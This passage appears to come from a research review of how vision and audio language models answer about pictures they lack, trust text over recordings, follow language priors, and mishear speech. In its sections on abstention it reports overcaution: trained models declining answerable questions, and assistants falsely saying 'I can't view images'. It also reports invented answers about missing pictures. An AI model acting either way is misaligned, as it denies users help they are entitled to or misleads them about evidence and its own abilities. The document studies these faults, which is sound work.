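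They trained probes on two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. On the main pathway through the layers, the simple probes trained on these pairs were right 57 to 75% of the time, where chance is 50%. A classifier that used only the words of the replies scored 45 to 67%. The probes beat it on every benchmark, but sometimes narrowly. On one medical benchmark, for example, the probe for Ovis scored 68.0% and the classifier 66.7%. The activations therefore seem to hold some information about mirages that the words do not, but not much.

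Accuracy rose to between 71 and 97% when the probes used the difference between the activations with and without the picture. This is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had defined the labels by comparing the replies given with and without the picture, and nearly identical replies tend to come from similar activations.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the question alone makes the answer likely and the model ignores the picture. In the other, the model internally represents visual content that isn't there, which they call a spurious image. Their main evidence is that probes worked best on VQA-RAD, a set of short radiology questions that reveal little about the answer. To measure how much a question reveals, they took the log-probability of the correct answer given the question and subtracted its log-probability given only "What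 is the answer?" For Ovis, the average difference was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro but −0.41 on VQA-RAD, where the questions made the correct answer less likely on average. Models still produced mirages on VQA-RAD, so something other than clues in the question must be responsible.

That something may not be a spurious image. The researchers sorted questions from the other two benchmarks by whether a person would need the picture. This should have made a mixture of two mechanisms easier to separate, but the probes did not improve. The researchers describe their evidence as correlational and the two kinds as a hypothesis. Testing it would require changing the activations and seeing whether the mirages change.

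### Checking the picture before the answer

A developer can also leave the model alone and check its input. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, built a gate that compares the picture with the question before the model answers. It uses CLIP, a separate network that converts pictures and text into lists of numbers that are similar when the two match. At each layer of CLIP, the method finds the ten patches most similar to the question and averages their similarity. With a suitable picture, this average should rise in the later layers. The final score is a weighted sum:

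score = 0.50 × overall similarity + 0.25 × late-layer similarity + 0.15 × gain from early to late layers + 0.10 × slope across layers

The researchers tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K3, on 19,004 inputs. Each question appeared with the right picture, a wrong one from the same domain, a wrong one from another domain and a black one. Without a gate, the models produced mirages on 57.3 to 75.0% of all inputs. A quarter of the inputs had the right picture and so could not produce a mirage, which means the rate among the rest was 76 to 100%. The three models named here have since had successors.

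The gate reduced the mirage rate to 7.5% of all inputs, or one in ten of the unsuitable pictures. It correctly classified 83.5% of the inputs as suitable, unsuitable or blank. Adding other signals, including the model's own classification of the picture, lowered the mirage rate to between 5.9% and 7.2%. The extra checks added about 0.17 seconds to a response time of 2.7 seconds.

A gate of this kind detects whether the picture matches the question, so it may pass a picture that doesn't contain the answer. A blurred photo of a medicine bottle would probably pass with a question about the dose, even if nobody could read the label. Asadi and colleagues propose another check, in which a supervising program compares the model's answer with the answer it gives without the picture. In a companion study of a system for heart diagnosis, such checks reduced the mirage rate to zero.

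### Why training permits mirages

Ahmed and colleagues trace the problem to the training objective. In standard training, a model sees a question Q and a picture V and receives a penalty that depends on how much probability it gave to the correct answer A. The average penalty is L = E[−log p(A | Q, V)]. They prove that the best model that ignores the picture has a higher penalty than the best model that uses it by exactly

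I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V),

where H measures uncertainty. The difference is therefore the amount by which seeing the picture reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already has the question.

Suppose the answer to "Is the heart enlarged?" is no for 90% of the X-rays in the training data, and the X-ray always settles it. A model that ignores the X-ray and gives "no" a 90% probability has an average training loss 0.47 bits per question higher than a model that reads the X-ray perfectly. If half the answers were yes, the best a model could do without the X-ray would be 1 bit worse. The more predictable the answers are, the less training discourages a model from ignoring the pictures. For 46.1% of the questions that Ahmed and colleagues used, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the picture.

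Their second argument is that ordinary training data contain no missing or mismatched pictures. Nothing in training specifies what the model should do with them. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model then answers as if it had averaged over the pictures that usually accompany such a question:

p(a | q, no picture) = ∫ p(a | q, v) p̂(v | q) dv,

where p̂(v | q) is how likely picture v is to accompany question q. This would account for the lean towards disease, because medical pictures tend to enter training collections when they show something noteworthy. But the averaging is an assumption. It does not follow from the training objective.

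The first argument shows that training doesn't penalize a model for ignoring pictures, but not that training causes it to ignore them. The second has better experimental support. When the researchers further trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on questions with the correct pictures, it lost most of its tendency to decline to answer. Its mirage rate on unsuitable pictures rose from 44.7% to 96.4%, while its accuracy on suitable ones improved.

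### Training a model to decline

Their remedy, called TIDE, has two stages. The first trains only the projector between the image encoder and the language model. For each question, it compares the correct picture with four incorrect ones and raises the correct picture's similarity to the question relative to the others. The penalty is −log[exp(s₀/0.2) / Σ exp(sₖ/0.2)], where s₀ is the correct picture's similarity score and the sum covers all five scores, s₀ to s₄. The penalty is small only when the correct picture scores clearly higher than the rest.

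The second stage trains small add-on weights in the language model. Each of 3,000 questions appears four times, with its correct picture, a black picture, a wrong picture from the same domain and a wrong picture from another domain. The target reply for the correct picture is the usual answer. The target for the black picture states that the image is blank, and the target for the wrong pictures states that the image does not show what the question asks about.

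The researchers applied the method to ten open models in 15 training runs, repeating some models with different random seeds. They tested each model on 1,000 new questions in the same four versions. The mirage rate on unsuitable pictures fell in every run, from 45.0–88.2% before training to 2.9–18.1% after. GPT-5.5 graded the replies using a written caption of the picture each model had received. Compared with human labels, it caught nearly all the mirages but also flagged many replies that were not mirages, so the true rates are probably lower both before and after training.

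The effect on Qwen2.5-VL-7B depended on the type of picture. Averaged over four seeds, the mirage rate fell from 73.9% to 0.4% for black pictures and from 23.7% to 3.5% for pictures from another domain, but only from 37.5% to 24.4% for pictures from the same domain.

To find out which examples mattered, the researchers repeated only the second stage with different training sets and tested the results on a separate set of 500 questions. False abstention here means declining to answer even though the picture is the correct one.

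| Training examples for Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Mirage rate | False abstention |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.7% | 1.6% |
| Correct pictures only | 96.4% | 0.0% |
| Correct and black pictures | 61.1% | 0.0% |
| Correct pictures and both kinds of wrong picture | 12.8% | 26.4% |
| All four versions | 6.1% | 22.2% |
| Correct pictures, some with unanswerable questions | 77.3% | 0.4% |

Training on examples with black pictures eliminated mirages about black pictures but did not reduce mirages about wrong pictures. Teaching the model to decline unanswerable questions about a correct picture didn't carry over to wrong pictures either. The model needs training examples in which the picture itself is the reason to decline. The wrong pictures in these examples don't need careful selection, since randomly chosen ones worked equally well.

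The table also shows that most of the improvement comes from the second stage. The first stage alone raised this model's mirage rate from 45.0 to 72.6%. Ahmed and colleagues prove that a model that ignores pictures cannot be optimal under a contrast between right and wrong pictures, but their proof covers a different formula from the one they used in the first stage. When they trained with the formula from the proof, the mirage rate stayed near its original level. The theory may explain why mirages occur, but the method succeeds mainly because of the added examples.

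The improvement carried over to MMStar, a benchmark the researchers had not used in training. The mirage rate there fell from 38.0% to 5.2%, with almost no change in accuracy. Among the original models, the larger one did somewhat better. The mirage rate was 45.0% for Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters and 28.1% for the 72-billion-parameter version. Training lowered the larger model's rate to 10.1%.

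### Declining when the picture holds the answer

Reducing mirages increased false abstention, where a model declines a question it should have answered. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, false abstention rose from 2.6% of questions with correct pictures to an average of 14.8%, ranging from 3.5 to 25.0% depending on the random seed. One run of another open model, InternVL3-8B, reached the lowest mirage rate (2.9%) but declined 44.3% of the questions it should have answered, and its accuracy fell from 52.9 to 35.9%. A model that declined everything would have no mirages, so a mirage rate means little without the false abstention rate.

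Developers can adjust this balance after training. Ahmed and colleagues made the first word of the decline reply slightly less likely, which reduced false abstention in one run from 29.2% to 10.0%, with mirages at 10.3%. Instructing the original model to abstain when necessary gave a worse balance. Mirages fell to 7.0%, but the model declined 38.0% of the questions with correct pictures. A gate based on a network similar to CLIP matched the trained model on both kinds of error but gave fewer correct answers, because a gate can only block answers, not improve them.

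Which error is worse depends on the use. If the user is photographing a medicine label, a needless "I can't tell" means taking another photo, while an invented dose could cause harm. For someone sorting socks, frequent abstentions would make the assistant useless. The Cornell diaries showed that needless abstention also occurs outside the laboratory.

An assistant can also deny an ability it has, for example by replying "I can't view images" to a photo it has received. This is more misleading than an ordinary "I can't tell", because the user may conclude that sending a clearer photo is pointless. One plausible cause is that language models learn from large amounts of text in which earlier chatbots truthfully said they could not see or hear.

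Whether an assistant is right to say it can't hear something can depend on its design. "I can't hear your tone of voice" is true in a pipeline that works from transcripts but false for an audio-language model. Gemini loses stereo information, so it should decline to say whether a siren came from the left or the right, but it can still say that there was a siren.

Mirage tests cannot detect this error. Phantom-0 counts any reply that the model cannot see an image as a success, so a model that always denied having sight would score perfectly. Ahmed and colleagues include such replies in false abstention without counting them separately, so their frequency is unknown. For users, a photo of a handwritten number they already know would be a better check than asking "What is in the picture?", which is unreliable because a mirage could be convincing.

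### What makes a model refuse

A refusal does not prove that the model has noticed a lack of evidence. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, October 2026) tested three small open models, InternVL3-2B, InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 900 questions that could not be answered from their pictures. Some questions had a false premise, some were too vague, some needed context from outside the picture, and about a third were subjective or philosophical. Another model classified each reply as an attempted answer, a refusal for lack of evidence, a refusal on safety grounds, or a refusal with no clear reason.

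Without special instructions, the three models refused 13.9, 26.6 and 34.7% of the questions. When the researchers added an instruction before the question to refuse if the image did not contain enough evidence, the rates rose to 40.9, 65.4 and 65.0%. A vaguer instruction, to refuse any request that "should not be answered", had a larger effect on the smallest model, which refused 55.3%. Since this instruction does not mention evidence, some of the increase probably reflects a greater readiness to refuse rather than better judgment of the picture.

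Moving the evidence instruction from before the question to after it lowered refusals by about 8 percentage points in both InternVL models but raised them by 14.9 points in Qwen. An instruction to refuse only harmful requests should have made no difference to these harmless questions. When it came before the question, it changed Qwen's overall refusal rate by just 1.6 points, but 21.8% of the replies moved to a different group, with some questions newly refused and others newly answered.

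Suresh and colleagues next compared four kinds of further training, all on the same type of unanswerable question. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example replies. DPO, ORPO and SimPO use pairs of replies and make the better one more likely. The table shows the share of test questions that each version refused without any added instruction.

| Model | Original | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
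|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9% | 87.7% | 40.4% | 83.9% | 20.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6% | 90.3% | 31.1% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7% | 94.9% | 88.7% | 94.2% | 38.9% |

Despite the high rates, many replies had a new fault. They both refused and tried to answer, as in "The photo doesn't show what he does for a living, but he is a surgeon." In the original models, at most 5.3% of replies were mixed in this way. In InternVL3-2B, the share reached 33.2% after ORPO training and 30.8% after supervised fine-tuning. The models had learned to word a refusal better than they had learned to stop after it. A mixed reply can be useful if the second half is clearly marked as a guess, but otherwise the user has to decide which half to believe.

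The researchers also checked whether training had made the models refuse too often. None of the trained versions refused to describe any of the 176 test pictures, and accuracy on a general benchmark did not change measurably. But a request to describe a picture is very easy to satisfy, and a model that can describe a medicine bottle may still decline to read the dose on it. False abstention was common when the trained models of Ahmed and colleagues had to answer specific questions about correct pictures.

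Finally, Suresh and colleagues changed the models' activations directly. They averaged the activations for questions a model refused and for those it answered, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction v. On new questions, they shifted the model's activations h along this direction to h′ = h + αv/‖v‖, where α sets the strength. Refusals rose by 1.1 to 15.1 percentage points under every instruction they tried, whereas random directions of the same strength did not reliably increase them. Depending on the model and instruction, 43 to 82% of the new refusals cited a lack of evidence. The direction influences whether the model refuses, but the experiment does not show that the model normally uses it to determine whether a picture contains the answer.

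## When text outweighs the picture or the sound

In a mirage, the model has no picture to use. More often, it receives a picture or recording but answers from text anyway. That text may be part of the request, such as an inaccurate caption or transcript. It may also come from the training data, which contains many statements that bananas are yellow and dogs have four legs. Researchers call expectations learned this way "language priors."

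The two sources need different tests. Researchers measure how much weight a model gives to text in the request by adding a false statement to that text. They measure how much weight it gives to a language prior by altering a familiar object and asking a neutral question about it.

### What the picture contributes

A wrong answer does not show whether the model ignored the picture or used it but gave it too little weight. To separate these cases, one can compare how likely an answer is with and without the picture:

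contribution of the image = log p(answer | image, question) − log p(answer | question)

The second term is the language prior. *Breaking the Illusion* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce hallucinations, also writes the prior as the answer's probability given the text alone.

Suppose someone photographs a banana painted blue and asks what colour it is. The probabilities below are invented, and the contributions are in bits, using base-2 logarithms.

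| Answer | Probability without the photo | Probability with the photo | Contribution of the photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.58 |
| Blue | 0.01 | 0.30 | +4.91 |

Without the photo, "yellow" is 90 times as likely as "blue". The photo makes "blue" 30 times as likely as before and "yellow" two-thirds as likely. That still leaves "yellow" twice as likely as "blue", so the model answers "yellow". It would have given the same answer if it had ignored the photo.

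The language prior is awkward to measure, because a model may behave differently once it has no picture at all. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, kept the picture and blurred only the region that the question was about. His index averages the same kind of difference over every token the model might produce next:

VSI = Σ p(a | image, question) × [log p(a | image, question) − log p(a | blurred image, question)]

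Across six open models and three benchmarks, the index was below 0.05 for 40 to 97% of the questions, which means the blur hardly affected the output. Zhang then took 83 of these questions and trained probes on each model's image encoder. The probes could tell blurred pictures from sharp ones 72 to 79% of the time, but blurring changed the model's most likely next token for only 2 to 11% of the questions.

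This is weaker evidence than it seems that models ignore pictures. A probe can detect blur without detecting the answer, and a blurred dog is often still recognisable, in which case the answer should stay the same. The insensitive answers were also not always worse. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the least sensitive fifth of answers contained more errors than the most sensitive fifth on one benchmark (10.5% against none) but fewer on another (15% against 25%). Tests are easier to interpret when the text points to one answer and the picture or sound points to another.

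### A false description against a recording

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) built such a test for seven open audio-language models in *When Audio and Text Disagree*. Its 3,000 samples cover three tasks: answering questions about everyday sounds, recognising emotion in speech, and identifying non-verbal human sounds. The models answered each question under four conditions: given no description of the recording, a faithful one, a contradictory one, or an irrelevant one. GPT-4o wrote the faithful and contradictory descriptions. For a recording of people talking, these could be "There are people speaking" and "There are no people speaking."

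The table gives accuracy on the questions about everyday sounds.

| Model | No description | Faithful | Contradictory | Irrelevant | Text influence rate (contradictory) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio-Chat | 87.8% | 100.0% | 1.7% | 87.9% | 98.3% |
| Qwen2-Audio-Instruct | 87.5% | 100.0% | 1.5% | 75.5% | 98.3% |
| SALMONN-7B | 62.2% | 99.4% | 1.7% | 73.8% | 97.3% |
| SALMONN-13B | 70.0% | 99.4% | 2.7% | 55.3% | 96.6% |
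| Gazelle | 60.5% | 87.2% | 3.5% | 43.6% | 96.4% |
| Audio-Flamingo2 | 68.0% | 90.4% | 35.3% | 57.5% | 58.7% |
| SeaLLMs-Audio-7B | 72.8% | 99.9% | 1.3% | 81.8% | 98.4% |

For contradictory descriptions, the text influence rate counts the answers that were correct without a description and became wrong with one. The printed formula divides this count by the number of all samples, but that cannot give the reported 98.3% for Qwen-Audio-Chat, which got only 87.8% of its answers right without a description. Dividing by the number of originally correct answers does fit the reported figures. On that reading, 98.3% of the answers Qwen-Audio-Chat had got right from the sound became wrong when it was given a false description.

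An accuracy of 1.7% on yes-or-no questions is far worse than guessing, which shows that the model took its answer from the description almost every time. This also explains its perfect score with faithful descriptions. On the emotion task, six of the seven models scored 0.1% or less with contradictory text, although they had scored only 24.5 to 49.9% without it.

Audio-Flamingo2 was the most resistant, and its larger versions were slightly more resistant than its smaller ones. All seven models predate the assistants of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of how often a current assistant would make this mistake.

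### Was the model only obeying?

The prompt introduced the text as "descriptions derived from audio content", said it might be accurate, inaccurate or irrelevant, and included an instruction to use discretion. A person given a poor recording and a note like this might sensibly trust the note, assuming that someone had listened carefully before writing it. Some of the effect could therefore come from the model following the request as it interpreted it.

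Wang and colleagues told Qwen2-Audio-Instruct to prioritise the audio over the text description, and its accuracy with contradictory text rose only from 1.5% to 1.8%. If the model had followed the text only because it interpreted doing so as the request, the new instruction should have raised accuracy much more. Asking the model to reason step by step raised accuracy to 2.2%. Warning it about its tendency to trust text helped more, though most of its answers were still wrong. The paper gives the accuracy with this warning as 17.4% in one place and 6.9% in another.

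Obedience alone therefore cannot explain the result, though the experiment does not rule it out as a contributor. The model might be bad at following instructions about which source to trust. A better test would attribute the false statement to someone who had never heard the recording.

Training helped more than instructions. The researchers fine-tuned the same model on 1,000 everyday-sound and emotion examples with mismatched text. Accuracy with contradictory text rose to 42.1% on everyday sounds and from zero to 43.8% on emotion, but only from 11.8% to 17.7% on the third task, which was left out of the training. The model also became worse at using true descriptions. On the emotion task, its accuracy with faithful text fell from 100% to 60.6%. It had apparently learned to distrust descriptions in familiar tasks more than it had learned to compare them with the sound.

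Wang and colleagues argue that the model detects the conflict internally. Classifiers using its last layer distinguished inputs with faithful text from inputs with contradictory text 98% of the time. But the two kinds of text differ in wording and lead to different answers, and a classifier could rely on either difference even if the model had not compared the text with the sound. Running the same classifiers on the text without the recording would show how much of the 98% depends on a comparison.

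### How text and speech compete inside a model

In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) later looked for the mechanism. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "Stoppard has been married three times" and "Stoppard has been married two times". They gave a model one sentence as text and the other as synthetic speech, then asked how many times Stoppard had been married, with "three" and "two" as the choices.

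Text dominance was much milder here. Qwen2-Audio followed the text in about 70% of cases when the text came after the audio, but in 47 to 50% when the audio came last, so it had no clear preference in that order. Ultravox, the other main model, followed the text in 56 to 66% of cases in either order. How strongly a model favours text evidently depends heavily on the task and prompt layout, so a single rate for a model is not very informative.

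The obedience problem applies to this design too. The example prompt labels the text "Transcript:", and its question about Stoppard doesn't specify whether to go by the recording, so neither answer is really an error. Cho and colleagues therefore treat an even split as a balance point, not a measure of correctness.

To find which parts of the network carry each kind of input, they ran the model on a sentence and on its altered partner, in one medium at a time. They then estimated how much each component (an attention head or a neuron) contributed to the difference in the answer:

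S(v) = (activation of v on the original − activation of v on the altered version) · average gradient

The gradient measures how strongly the gap between the two answers' scores responds to that component, averaged over five points between the two inputs. The researchers ranked the components by this score and kept the smallest set that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance when all the others took their values from the altered sentence. This set, which they call a circuit, contained 20% of the components in Qwen2-Audio and 10% in Ultravox.

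The text and audio circuits in Qwen2-Audio hardly overlapped at the positions of the sentence, but they overlapped much more at the question and where the answer begins. Swapping the two circuits at those later positions did little harm, whereas swapping them at the sentence positions ruined performance. So the model processes text and audio separately at first, then uses largely shared circuits to reach the answer.

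The researchers next disabled one circuit at a time by replacing its activations with average values. Disabling the text circuit raised the share of answers that followed the audio from 33–44% to 67–85% in Qwen2-Audio, depending on the type of sentence, and from 18–37% to 81–95% in Ultravox. The models had therefore retained what the speaker said even when they answered from the text.

Cho and colleagues conclude that the text circuit "actively suppresses" the audio, but their experiment does not establish this. Removing the text evidence from a choice between two answers would favour the audio even if the text had not been weakening the audio signal. To demonstrate suppression, they would have to show that the audio signal itself is weaker when conflicting text is present.

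### Back-patching

The same paper proposes a repair called back-patching, which needs no retraining. It relies on the finding that the numbers representing the audio become more similar to those representing text in the later layers. By then, few layers remain in which they could affect the answer. Back-patching moves them to an earlier point:

1. Run the model and save the activations at the audio tokens in a late layer, or in a window of three or five layers around it.
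2. Run the model again. At an early layer, replace the activations at the audio tokens with the saved ones.
3. Let the remaining layers continue as usual, so that they process the mature version of the audio a second time.

With source layer s, destination layer d and a window reaching i layers to each side, the replacement is

h(d + j) ← h(s + j), for j from −i to i,

applied only at the audio tokens. The researchers tried different pairs of layers on 50 examples for each model, language and sentence type, and tested the best pair on 100 others. In Qwen2-Audio, the best source was often layer 31 and the best destination one of the first few layers.

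Across eight languages, the share of answers that followed the audio rose from 30% to 46% in Qwen2-Audio and from 41% to 48% in Ultravox. When text and audio agreed, Qwen2-Audio's accuracy stayed at about 92%, so the repair did not noticeably hurt its handling of ordinary requests. The gains in English were smaller, at 10 percentage points for Qwen2-Audio and 3 for Ultravox. With natural voices instead of synthetic speech, Qwen2-Audio gained 13 points on average and Ultravox only 2.

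The repair also depends on choosing the right layers. Using one fixed pair of layers for all languages and sentence types raised Qwen2-Audio's average by only 6 points and made the English result worse. A developer would have to repeat the search for layers for each use, which is hard to do for free conversation.

Back-patching also made the audio activations in Qwen2-Audio about 46% larger on average. Some of the benefit may come from this increase in size rather than from the later-layer content. Scaling up the original early-layer activations by the same amount would test this.

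Even a reliable version of back-patching would only shift the balance towards the audio. In Qwen3-Omni-30B, a newer model tested in English, it raised the share of audio-based answers from 48% to 64%, past the balance point. Back-patching does not identify which source is correct, so this shift helps when the transcript is wrong and hurts when the transcript is right and the recording is noisy.

### Five-legged animals and blue bananas

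Language priors can produce the same kind of error even when the request contains no false statement. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures of 91 familiar animals with an extra leg, giving 23 birds three legs and 68 mammals five. People checked the pictures and kept only clear ones. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

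The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five models answered every question correctly on a set of unaltered pictures of animals and other familiar subjects. On the altered animals they averaged 2.12% accuracy, and 94% of the wrong answers gave the animal's normal number of legs. People could count the legs almost perfectly after looking for two seconds.

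The full test also includes altered logos, flags, chess positions, game boards, optical illusions and grids in which one cell breaks the pattern. Average accuracy over all seven kinds was 17.05%. Removing the background more than doubled it, to 38.14%, while printing the subject's name above the picture lowered it to 12.56%. Both results suggest that recognising a familiar subject leads models to give the familiar answer. Telling the models to answer only from what is visible raised accuracy by less than two points, much as the instruction to prioritise audio did for Qwen2-Audio. Vo and colleagues report that GPT-5 and Grok-4 failed in similar ways, but those models too now have successors.

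Models favour the picture over their priors more often in simpler cases. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, showed ten open models 493 objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana. The colour in the picture got a higher final score than the usual colour in 58 to 96% of cases, depending on the model. This share rose with size in both InternVL2 (from 58% at 8 billion parameters to 87% at 26 billion) and Qwen2-VL (from 75% at 7 billion to 96% at 72 billion).

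The models and the scoring differ from those in the leg test, but so does the strength of the visual evidence. A blue banana is blue all over, while an extra leg takes up a small part of the picture, looks like the other legs and matters only if the model counts. In the earlier formula, the colour probably contributes enough to outweigh a strong prior, whereas the leg contributes too little.

### Information that the answer does not reflect

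The contribution could be small because the encoder never captured the extra leg. Vo and colleagues tested this in LLaVA-OneVision, using a small open version whose language model has half a billion parameters. They trained probes at successive stages to tell four-legged mammals from five-legged ones, then did the same with drawings of four or five rectangles, which have no familiar answer.

| Stage | Four or five legs | Four or five rectangles |
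|---|---|---|
| Probe on the encoder's output | 95.26% | 99.42% |
| Probe after the projector | 91.24% | 98.41% |
| Probe on the last layer of the language model | 89.08% | 100.00% |
| The model's own answer | 49.71% | 65.52% |

Guessing would score 50%. The model answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals, although a probe could still detect the difference in its last layer.

The rectangles make this harder to attribute to priors alone. The model got a third of them wrong with no memorised answer to mislead it, so it was also poor at putting into words a count that its activations contained. The probe results also need caution, because an image generator had added the fifth leg, and a probe could learn to recognise traces of the editing without registering the number of legs. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) argues more generally that researchers should compare a probe's accuracy with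 its results on control tasks, which show how much the probe could learn by itself.

For the blue bananas, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also measured how far a model's activations for the altered picture were from its activations for a normal one. In most of the ten models, the distance was about the same whether the model went on to name the colour in the picture or the usual one. The gap between the two colours' scores in the last layer did predict success, but it explains little because it is already close to being the answer.

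These tests use deliberately odd pictures. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) used ordinary photographs. They asked two open models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about the colour, material or shape of objects in roughly 6,000 pictures. For each wrong answer, they checked whether the visual tokens contained the right one. Their method converts each visual token into a ranking of the words in the vocabulary and tests whether, for example, "red" ranks above other colours in the part of the picture that shows the traffic light. In these models the visual tokens come before the question, so the question cannot affect them, and any evidence in them must come from the picture or from what the model associates with it.

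By this method, the evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. The researchers also calculated lower limits, to allow for mistakes by the probe:

share of errors with unused evidence ≥ 1 − P(probe finds nothing) / P(probe finds nothing after added noise)

The lower bound assumes that the probe is at least as likely to find nothing when the evidence is missing as when noise partly hides the object. The bound is 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

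They then increased the attention from every text token to the part of the picture containing the object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports their diagnosis, but about three quarters of the errors with supposedly usable evidence remained, so directing attention to the right place is evidently only part of the problem. The method also requires someone to mark where the object is, so it is useful for diagnosis but not yet as a remedy.

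### Comparing the explanations

If language priors cause these errors, the wrong answers should match common knowledge, and they should become rarer when the subject is harder to recognise. The results with animal pictures support the first prediction, and the results with backgrounds removed support the second. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) adds evidence from inside five models. Disabling the attention heads that promote the familiar answer changed 68 to 96% of the answers based on prior knowledge, but only 0.8 to 7.5% of those based on the picture. With a different comparison, the second range widened to 1.8–40.6%. Some of the difference is expected, because the researchers chose those heads for promoting the familiar answer.

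In the leg-counting paper, some of the misleading expectations came from the picture itself rather than from language priors. Vo and colleagues drew their patterned grids from scratch, so no text on the internet could have taught a model what the odd cell should contain. Accuracy was still only 22.44%, and more than half of the wrong answers matched the pattern of the surrounding cells. Removing language priors would also be a poor remedy. *Seeing is Believing* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that they help with reasoning even though they often mislead perception.

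The second explanation is a weak training signal. Ahmed and colleagues proved that the more predictable the answers are, the less a model gains from using the picture during training. Photographs of five-legged dogs are rare, so a model that answers "four" without counting is almost never penalised. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) found that many models repeat their answer after an illusion has changed, and it lists the lack of training on such altered pictures among the likely causes. If this is right, training that rewards attention to the evidence should help. Models trained to count did score 36.02% on the altered objects, about twice the average of the five commercial models, and fine-tuning on mismatched text made Qwen2-Audio far less dependent on false descriptions. Yet Qwen2-Audio's improvement hardly carried over to a new task, which suggests that models learn a narrow habit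 from a few examples of conflict.

These two explanations are compatible. The model relies on the prior, and the training signal explains why it did not learn to check the prior against the picture.

Loss of information between the parts is a more distinct alternative, because it predicts that probes will fail after some stage. The leg-counting probes did not fail. Their accuracy fell by about four points at the projector and two more by the last layer, while the model's own answers were no better than guessing. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) found that the language model could largely make up for weakened image features in three models. However, *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that on tasks that involve outlining objects, visual information grew through the first two thirds of the language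 model and then dropped steeply. Some of it may therefore disappear late, after the projector has passed it on intact.

Visual detail does sometimes get lost. The probe found no evidence of it in 15.6% of LLaVA's errors and 30% of Qwen's, and those questions were about colour, material and shape, which survive compression better than small print. When an assistant reads a 200 mg dose as 100 mg, a probe at each stage could show whether the digits reached the language model, but this requires access to the model's activations, which users of commercial assistants do not have. Users can instead photograph the label again from closer up. If the answer changes to 200 mg, lost detail is the more likely cause. If it stays at 100 mg even though the digits now fill the frame, the model is probably relying on what such labels usually contain.

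## What gets lost when a request is spoken

An assistant receives a typed request exactly as the user wrote it, but it has to work out the words of a spoken request from the sound and can mishear them. Even a perfect transcript leaves out who was speaking and how they said it.

### One sentence, three questions

Suppose the parent with the fever syrup asks aloud, "Can he have two spoonfuls tonight?" The meaning of the question depends on which word the parent stresses.

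| Stressed word | What the parent probably wants to know | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| he | Whether this medicine suits him as well as his sister | His age |
| two | Whether he can have two spoonfuls and not just one | The dose on the label |
| tonight | Whether he has to wait until morning | The time of his last dose |

An ordinary transcript contains the same six words in all three cases. An assistant that works from it has to guess which question the parent meant, or give a longer answer that covers all three.

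Some stress can be predicted from the words alone. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, measured how much, using audiobook recordings in which software had labelled each word as not prominent, prominent or very prominent. A baseline that gave every word its most common label was right 62.0% of the time. The best model that had only the text reached 68.8%, and the best model that had the recording reached 84.7%. Text models of very different sizes made many of the same errors, so the limit seems to come from the text. When two narrators had read the same passage, the labels for their recordings matched for only 63.8% of the words. Prompting a language model to predict the emphasis worked no better than the baseline, even with GPT-5.5.

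### Misheard and invented words

A microphone picks up the voice along with other sounds in the room. Speech recognition software can often work out a muffled word from context, but context helps least with names and numbers, because many alternatives fit equally well. "Fifteen millilitres" and "fifty millilitres" sound similar, and both are ordinary phrases. An accent that was rare in the training recordings makes such confusions more likely.

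The usual measure of transcription quality treats all words alike:

word error rate = (substituted + missing + added words) / words spoken

If the parent says "Can he have fifteen millilitres tonight?" and the transcript has "fifty", the error rate is 1/6, or 17%. The rate is the same if the transcript drops "can", which hardly matters. In *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, Hussein (2026) proposes that clinicians list the critical failures for a medical voice system in advance, and that a good average should not make up for any of them. The proposal is untested, but it addresses a real weakness of the error rate, which counts harmful and harmless errors equally.

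Speech recognition software also writes words that nobody said. Systems such as OpenAI's Whisper write a transcript token by token, much as a language model writes an answer. During a pause or a burst of noise, the text can continue fluently even when little in the audio supports it. If a separate model then answers from the transcript, the error is hard to catch because that model receives only normal-looking text.

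Newer systems differ in how often they do this. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *NYUAD at ImageEval Shared Tasks*, compared transcripts of spoken questions in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety of the language. Google's Chirp 3 made the fewest errors, and Whisper-1 sometimes substituted words. Gemma-4-12B, a general-purpose model used for transcription, did worst and frequently invented phrases. The comparison is based on examples and gives no error rates. In one example, Gemma turned a question about the setting of a musical performance into nonsense but kept most of the words for "mountain valley" and "desert at sunset", two of the possible answers, so a model given the picture could still have chosen correctly.

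*EverydayMMQA* (Alam, Shahroor and colleagues, 2025) found that adding the image recovered much of the performance that models had lost to speech and transcript errors. But an image can't restore details that were only spoken, such as how many spoonfuls a parent asked about when sharing a photo of a medicine bottle.

### The same question, typed and spoken

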